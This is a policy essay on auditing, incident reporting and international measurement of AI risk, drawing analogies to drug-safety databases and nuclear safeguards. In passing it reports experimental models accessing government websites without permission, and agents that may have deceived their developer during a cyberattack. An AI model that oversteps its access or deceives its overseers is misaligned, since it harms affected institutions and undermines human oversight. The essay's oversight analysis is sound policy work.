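On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. According to Mondaq, the accord has four layers that each company should have: internal controls on its models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor that also checks them, and an independent board committee that makes sure someone fixes any problems.

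The accord is voluntary and has no penalties. It doesn't define what counts as an independent auditor or require anyone to publish the results. The auditor assesses whether the controls work as intended, which is useful but provides little evidence about the accuracy of a risk estimate. A company with excellent monitoring could still have published an estimate that was a tenth of the incident rate its monitors later found.

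The accord may matter more as a promise Congress can cite. It suggests that turning its steps into law may eventually make sense, so the signatories would find it awkward to oppose mandatory audits in principle.

### Compelling, publishing and auditing

Making companies hand over data is probably the most valuable thing a government can do, because almost every other check depends on it. How much the data can show depends on which figures companies must report. American robotaxi companies must report crashes but not mileage, and California will collect the number of crisis referrals chatbots make but not the number of users. Requiring mileage and user numbers as well would make it possible to calculate rates.

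More governments are considering such powers. According to UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*, a parliamentary committee in Australia has recommended independent audits in which experts would get access to AI companies' systems and have to report the risks they find. The committee wrote to the prime minister after learning that OpenAI's experimental models had accessed government websites without permission, and that the company had taken months to identify the problem and inform the government.

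Publishing the results takes few resources by comparison, but governments often don't do it. In June 2026, Trump signed an executive order letting a group led by the National Security Agency examine new models for up to 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) says that the White House intends to keep the group's framework secret, and that the administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to stop publishing its assessments of models.

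Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could help attackers. De Mooy suggests publishing yearly statistics on how many models the group reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. The most useful addition for testing estimates would be for the group to predict what each model would do in use, seal the prediction when the model is released and publish it a year later.

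Governments can also audit the AI they use. They already have the records and don't need a company's permission. The Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's spending and performance, has done this longer than most. In 2022 it tested nine government algorithms against a published list of requirements and found that only three met all of them. The police, for example, weren't checking their crime-prediction system for bias.

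In 2024 the court surveyed 70 Dutch government organisations and counted 433 AI systems, of which only about 5% appeared in the public register of algorithms. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of the systems in use, and for about a third they didn't know whether the system was performing as expected. Few governments have asked their own departments whether their AI systems perform as expected, which is close to what someone auditing a risk estimate would ask.

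An audit office still needs a complete list of systems. New York City's agencies report their algorithmic tools every year, and the March 2026 list was the longest so far. But Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller criticised the city for relying on agencies to report their own tools. His office had found the same weakness in Local Law 144. Purchasing records and software inventories would give auditors a list to compare with the agencies' reports.

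### Licensed private auditors or agency review

Supporters of the FRONTIER Act want government-licensed private firms to do most of the assessing. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that this keeps oversight flexible, because assessors can improve their methods, whereas technical standards written into law go out of date. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, wants competing verifiers that are "accountable for real-world outcomes". Private firms can also hire specialists faster and pay them more than a government department can.

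Companies would choose and pay their own verifiers, which would create a conflict of interest. Keith reports that Utah's lawmakers are trying to work out how to prevent such conflicts. The FRONTIER Act would prohibit payments that depend on the result of the yearly audit and require verifiers to disclose their funding, but verifiers would still want to keep their clients. Only a handful of developers would be large enough to need a verifier, and a firm with three such clients would lose about a third of its income if one left.

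The bill also gives verifiers immunity from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. Some protection is necessary, since no small firm could insure against a billion-dollar loss. But the immunity means that Freedman's accountability for outcomes depends almost entirely on the Commerce Department's willingness to revoke licences. If there were only two or three verifiers, revoking one's licence would leave some developers without an assessor.

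Capacity is a problem for private auditors too. Few organisations have the skills, and many of those depend on the industry. The Commerce Department would have to decide, for example, whether METR's free computing credits are compatible with the independence a licence requires.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology argues that outside testers can't change what companies do unless someone can act on their findings. In a paper she co-wrote, she also warns of capture and of "regulatory moats" (rules that protect large companies from smaller competitors), and notes that focusing on catastrophe may mean neglecting harms to civil rights (Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026)). Some in the industry object to outside audits altogether. The trade group NetChoice said the auditing and data-sharing rules in an earlier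 draft of the bill could put trade secrets at risk (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*).

An agency that did the assessments itself wouldn't depend on fees from the companies it judged. It could compare several companies' confidential data, use classified information about attackers and order changes. The objections are mostly about competence. At the December debate Alan Butler, head of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, questioned whether existing federal agencies have the necessary expertise and coordination. New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 is a discouraging precedent, because the city department responsible struggled to find missing documents, a far easier task than judging a model.

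Politicians, as well as industry, can capture an agency. De Mooy describes how an export control order shut down Anthropic's leading models for nineteen days in the summer of 2026, without published criteria or a defined way for the company to get them reinstated. A developer that fears such an order has a reason to stay on good terms with the White House, whatever its safety record. An agency under political pressure might also approve a favoured company's model too easily, and outsiders couldn't detect this if its reviews were secret.

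There is good evidence that who hires the auditor matters more than whether the auditor is private. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) ran a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own auditors. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and repeated some of their measurements. Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The new arrangement made auditors about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less.

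A revised FRONTIER Act could copy this arrangement fairly easily. The Commerce Department would assign a verifier to each developer and pay it from the registration fees the bill already lets the department collect from large developers. The department would then use its power to order new assessments on a random sample, including some where nobody suspected a problem. Repeating a measurement works best when there is something definite to measure, as with smoke from a chimney. A second verifier could easily recount the incidents in a log or relabel a sample of flagged conversations, but it would have much more trouble showing that the first had misjudged the probability of an epidemic.

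## What international bodies can do

A national regulator can demand records only from companies in its jurisdiction, and it mostly learns about harm in its own country. But people almost everywhere use the same few chatbots and agents. International bodies could make countries' records comparable and combine them. So far they have mostly produced definitions, questionnaires, tests and reviews of published research, and none appears to collect counts of AI misbehaviour together with data on how much the systems are used.

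### Common definitions

The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm an "AI hazard", which is closer to a near miss than to a hazard in the usual sense.

In *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025) turn these definitions into a reporting form that any country can use. They collected 88 possible questions from four existing sources and kept 29, of which seven are mandatory: the incident's title, a description, its connection to the AI system, its severity, the type of harm, supporting material and who is reporting it. The system's name is optional, so a complete report may not identify the product. The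 closest thing to a measure of use is an optional field for "breadth of deployment", with choices from "pilot project" to "widespread". Someone reporting an incident could choose "widespread" for a chatbot with 800 million weekly users or one with 8 million, so the field can't serve as a denominator for incident rates.

Laws also define incidents differently. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that the EU's AI Act covers harm that has happened, while California's SB 53 also covers some deception by a model even if it hasn't caused harm yet. But California counts a loss of control over a model only if it causes death or injury. The July attack on Hugging Face would probably count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the EU's code of practice, but in California it might count only if the agents had deceived OpenAI in the way the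 law describes. There is also no agreed rule for counting repeated failures. If one fault in a chatbot harms 1,000 people, one country could record one incident and another could record 1,000.

The OECD also runs a public incident monitor, which listed about 19,500 incidents and hazards in a recent copy. According to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day, and OpenAI's models pick out the relevant events. The OECD doesn't verify the articles. If an article appears more than four days after an event, the system is likely to record the article as a separate event. The monitor also includes predictions, such as an entry from 1 December 2026 headed "Warnings of Potential Global Asset Collapse Due to Advanced AI". Anyone using the total to test forecasts of harm would therefore be counting some forecasts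 as evidence.

The monitor shows that incidents have fallen as a share of AI news, but that share would also fall if the media ran more stories about AI companies' stock prices. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which can help to spot a new kind of harm.

### Company disclosure

In 2023 the G7 agreed on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers. Since February 2025 the OECD has published companies' own accounts of how they follow it. By 19 November 2026 the OECD had listed 60 reports, 25 from the first round and 35 published since 2 October. About 44 organisations have reported, 16 of them apparently in both rounds. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and a preparatory school in South Korea, but no Chinese organisations.

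Reports submitted under the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct* contain little about how often AI models misbehave. The framework begins with questions about how an organisation classifies, finds and tests for risks, rather than about these rates. In answer to the first question, Anthropic (2025) referred readers to its own website, while OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) described the company's Preparedness Framework. UDLAP, a Mexican university, summarised the first round of reports and found "few quantitative metrics" in most of them.

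Comparing the reports is also difficult. Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first 24 in *The HAIP Reporting Framework* and found that they ran from 9 to 60 pages. Thirteen described practices across the company, ten combined these with details of particular models, and one was more model-specific. Version 2.0 of the framework, launched in May 2026, separates model developers from companies that build or use applications, which should help. But the OECD's announcement (2026) mentions no requirement to publish usage or rates. More than 50 organisations pledged to use the new version, including Amazon, SoftBank and Mistral AI, but the November list had no new report from any of those three.

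Under the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, staff confirm that an organisation is based in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links. Nobody checks whether the answers are true, so the OECD can remove an organisation for giving false information only if someone else discovers it. Bogen and colleagues recommend stronger verification. The questionnaire could also ask which risk estimates a company published the year before and what it has measured since.

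### Shared measurement

Nine countries and the EU launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024. The network has since adopted a name that refers to measurement and evaluation. China is not a member. In their first joint exercise, the institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. In later exercises, they tested models in several languages, as well as agents that use tools.

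The first exercise showed that small differences in method could change the results, even when institutes tested the same model. In the multilingual work, AI graders and human reviewers sometimes disagreed about whether a reply was acceptable. These findings matter for anyone combining countries' figures, since a difference between French and Japanese results may come from the graders. But the exercises used prepared tests, so they couldn't show whether an estimate matched real use. To find that out, the institutes would need access to conversation logs, or at least to counts that someone else had checked.

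Suppose five countries each examine a random sample of 2 million conversations from people living there, and none finds a particular dangerous behaviour. By the rule of three, each country can exclude rates above

3 / 2,000,000 = 1.5 per million

If the countries combine their samples, they can exclude rates above

3 / 10,000,000 = 0.3 per million

Pooling also makes a rare behaviour easier to find. If the true rate is 0.3 per million everywhere, one country has a 45% chance of finding at least one case, while the five together have a 95% chance.

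The calculation assumes that all five use the same definition. If one country counts every reply that encourages self-harm and another counts only replies followed by an injury, their zeros mean different things. It also assumes equally good graders. If nᵢ is the size of a country's sample and sᵢ is its grader's sensitivity, the combined limit is roughly

3 / Σ (sᵢ × nᵢ)

If three graders catch every case and two catch half, the five samples count as only 8 million conversations, and the limit rises to about 0.38 per million. Any flags that turn out to be false must also be removed before a country reports zero.

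Double counting has a similar effect. If half of each country's sample came from the same batch of 1 million conversations, the five countries would have examined 6 million distinct conversations instead of 10 million, and the limit would be 0.5 per million. Countries could avoid this by dividing up users by place of residence before sampling.

The pooled limit applies only to the average of the five countries. Suppose the behaviour occurs 1.2 times per million conversations in one country, perhaps because the safeguards work badly in its language, and never in the others. The average is 0.24 per million, and there is still a 9% chance that nobody finds a case. The countries should therefore publish their separate results alongside the total. They need to exchange only a few numbers to do this, and can keep private conversations within their borders.

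### Pooled assessment

The International AI Safety Report combines research findings rather than data, and it doesn't recommend policies. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, about 100 experts contribute, and some 30 countries nominate advisers. Editions appeared in January 2025 and February 2026. The second warned of an "evaluation gap" between how systems perform in tests before release and in real use. The report's contributors can't compel companies to give them data.

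The United Nations also has a scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members in February 2026, over the objection of the United States. The panel must produce an annual assessment that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it. It includes experts from many countries outside the network of institutes, which may make its findings easier for those countries to accept. But it also works from existing research and can't demand company records.

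Both bodies could usefully keep a list of published risk estimates and report how each one turned out, even without new powers. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's 2021 report is a good precedent, since it compared earlier projections of warming with later temperatures. An AI version would start with few testable estimates, but companies might write clearer ones if they expected an international panel to check them later.

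### Urgent exchange

An annual report is no help when an agent is attacking computers in another country. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* reports that, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced on 25 September 2026 that the two countries would set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue. They planned another exchange by November. The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* reports that China calls the talks simply the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

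The channel matters because China is outside both the network of institutes and the Hiroshima reports. Neither government appears to have published what counts as an incident, how quickly it must warn the other, or any record of the channel's use. The rules for nuclear accidents are clearer. Five months after the Chernobyl accident in 1986, countries adopted a convention that requires a government to report an accident whose radiation could cross a border, and to give its time, its location and what is known about the cause. A notice of an AI incident could similarly state which system was involved, when the incident started, which systems it reached and whether anyone had stopped it.

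An emergency warning will often be wrong in its details, so it should not be treated as a finding. The two governments would do more to help test estimates if they later agreed on what had happened and published a yearly count of confirmed incidents, along with the amount of AI use that count covered.

### Drug side effects

For decades, medicine has pooled reports of suspected side effects that don't show how many people took the drug. Ten countries began sharing these reports in 1968 under a World Health Organization programme, after the drug thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre in Sweden runs the programme's database, VigiBase, which holds more than 40 million reports from over 150 countries.

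A report needs an identifiable patient, a reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. It doesn't show that the drug caused the reaction, and the database doesn't record how many people took the drug. Analysts therefore calculate how many reports they would expect if the drug and the reaction had no connection:

expected = reports of the drug × reports of the reaction / all reports

They then compare this with the number observed, using a score called the information component (IC):

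IC = log₂[(observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5)]

Adding 0.5 to each number keeps very small counts from producing extreme scores. A score of zero means the pair appears about as often as expected, and each additional point doubles its frequency relative to that expectation.

An AI database could use the same method. Suppose it holds 100,000 reports, of which 2,000 concern one chatbot and 500 concern self-harm. If the two were unrelated, 10 reports should mention both. If 40 do, the score is about 1.9, which corresponds to nearly four times the expected number. The chatbot's popularity has little effect on the score, because a service with more users should receive more reports of every kind.

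That would be a reason to investigate, but it wouldn't measure the risk. The chatbot might attract people who are already in distress, or a lawsuit might have prompted their families to report. As with the mix of robotaxi crashes, the score would also miss a chatbot that caused more of every type of harm. Drug regulators follow up a signal by examining individual cases and looking for prescription data or health records that provide a denominator. Signals from an AI database would need the same follow-up, and there would be no signals to follow up unless reporters were required to name the system.

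### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has a different job, which is to check whether governments are telling the truth. Most countries without nuclear weapons must declare their nuclear material. Inspectors count and weigh items, take samples, and use seals and cameras to detect changes between visits. They also compare the amounts on paper with the amount present:

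missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts with 100 kg, receives 40 kg and ships 35 kg, it should have 105 kg left. If inspectors find 103 kg, they must decide whether measurement error could explain the missing 2 kg.

Inspectors can't measure everything, so they take random samples. If there are N items and a serious diversion would require tampering with at least d of them, the number to inspect is roughly

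n = N × (1 − β^(1/d))

where β is the acceptable chance of missing the tampering. Suppose an AI company declares 1,000 batches of logs, and hiding a serious problem would mean altering at least ten. For a 95% chance of selecting an altered batch, an inspector would have to check about 259.

The inspector would also need a way to recognise an altered batch. At the end of each day, companies could deposit a cryptographic hash, a short code that changes if anyone edits the log. Like the IAEA's seals, the hash would let the inspector check that nobody had changed the log since that day, but not that the log was complete to begin with.

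An inspector could look for missing logs by adding up the computing a company says it used for customers, training and internal work, then comparing the total with its data centres' activity. If the centres did 100 units of work and the company can account for 95, the inspector should ask about the other five. This method is less precise than weighing plutonium, as nuclear inspectors do, because different tasks put different loads on a chip. The internal use an inspector is looking for may be smaller than the measurement error.

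| Feature | Drug reports | Nuclear declarations | AI records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main source | Doctors, patients and drug companies | Governments and plant operators | Developers, users and news reports |
| Total amount known | Not in the database | Declared and measured | Usually known to developers but unpublished |
| Duplicates | A common problem | Rare, since items can be tagged | A common problem |
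| Reason to conceal | Sometimes | Strong | Strong for some incidents |
| Can someone copy or delete the evidence? | Yes | Material can be hidden but not copied | Yes |

Public reports of AI harm are most like reports of drug side effects, because they come from many people, contain duplicates, and rarely prove the cause. Company logs are more like the declarations countries make about their nuclear material, because one party controls them and may have a reason to leave things out.

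The IAEA's history shows that inspectors can find evidence against a state's declaration but can also miss undeclared activity. In 1992 North Korea declared that it had separated plutonium once, but inspectors' samples indicated that it had done so several times. Before 1991, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme while inspectors checked the sites it had declared. The agency later gained wider powers to look for undeclared activity. AI inspectors would have the same difficulty detecting an unannounced internal model, and open-weight models would be even harder to inspect.

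### International audit standards boards

Countries could agree on how auditors should work before anyone sets up an inspectorate. *The necessity of AI audit standards boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2025) proposes a permanent board, involving companies, auditors, regulators and the public, that would keep updating audit standards as AI changes. The standards would cover a company's training, monitoring and safety culture as well as its finished models. Auditors would report serious failures even if the company had already fixed them, and would publish their confidentiality agreements so that readers knew what the auditors couldn't disclose.

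As part of their proposal, Manheim and colleagues suggest that developers state their predictions about a model before training it and compare them with the results afterwards. A board could extend this to predictions about how the model will be used after release, and set common rules for reporting a grader's errors.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposed the AI Assurance Levels, also proposes a non-profit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the US board that inspects the auditors of listed companies. It could withdraw accreditation from audit firms that did poor work, and governments would have the final say over its standards.

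That board's experience shows how serious the sovereignty objection can be. For years China refused to let it inspect the Chinese auditors of companies listed in New York, citing state secrets among other reasons. China agreed to inspections in 2022, after Congress had threatened to remove the companies from American exchanges. A country with a large market can therefore force access, but a small one usually can't. International accounting standards, by contrast, have spread voluntarily. A private board writes them, and more than 140 jurisdictions have chosen to require them, though the United States keeps its own standards for domestic companies. AI audit standards could spread the same way, but the countries that declined might include the ones with the most important developers.

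Trade secrets are easier to protect. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some auditors, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. The full report could go to the company's board and, in some cases, regulators, with a shorter version for the public. A foreign government should be able to use a properly checked error rate without seeing the model's source code.

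The worry about state control is harder to dismiss. A board that governments dominate could use safety tests to keep out foreign competitors or demand censorship, and a government with access to conversation logs could search them for dissidents. Manheim and colleagues are not entirely consistent. They argue that auditors should establish facts and lawmakers should set requirements, but they also want standards bodies to set tests that models must pass before development or release can continue. Establishing facts is a much safer role for an international board. It would let countries agree on how to measure a risk without agreeing on how much risk to accept.

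### Military and intelligence use

Military and intelligence use is the clearest gap. The EU's AI Act excludes it, and the UN panel's mandate covers only non-military AI. The OECD's incident form lists national defence among the functions an incident can affect, but governments don't have to fill in the form. Mistakes can kill people, and the organisation that made the mistake often holds all the evidence.

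Governments have good reasons for some of this secrecy. An enemy who knew that a system failed to recognise a certain vehicle in fog would use that vehicle in fog. But governments could safely disclose how many AI systems they use for broad purposes such as logistics, translation, intelligence analysis and choosing targets. They could also say how many of those systems had a written error estimate before use, and how many of those estimates were later checked.

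The US government has published similar totals. Its intelligence agencies disclose how many foreigners they target each year under one major surveillance programme (nearly 270,000 in 2023), and the government has published rates of rule violations for the same programme. Under a law passed in 2017, the Pentagon has published yearly counts of civilians killed or injured in its operations. It could add whether an AI system had helped to select the target.

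If an error rate is too sensitive to publish, a government could publish only the ratio of the observed rate to the estimated rate. Suppose a military estimated that a system would misidentify 2% of vehicles, and a check found that it misidentified 6%. Publishing the ratio of 3 would show that the estimate was far too low without revealing either rate. The government should also say whether chance could explain the difference.

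Someone outside the chain of command would have to check the figures. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office already audits military programmes and has staff with security clearances, and the intelligence agencies have inspectors general. Allies could agree on common definitions and have their own cleared auditors publish these ratios each year. Rivals are unlikely to open their systems to each other, so an international body could collect their declarations but probably not verify them.
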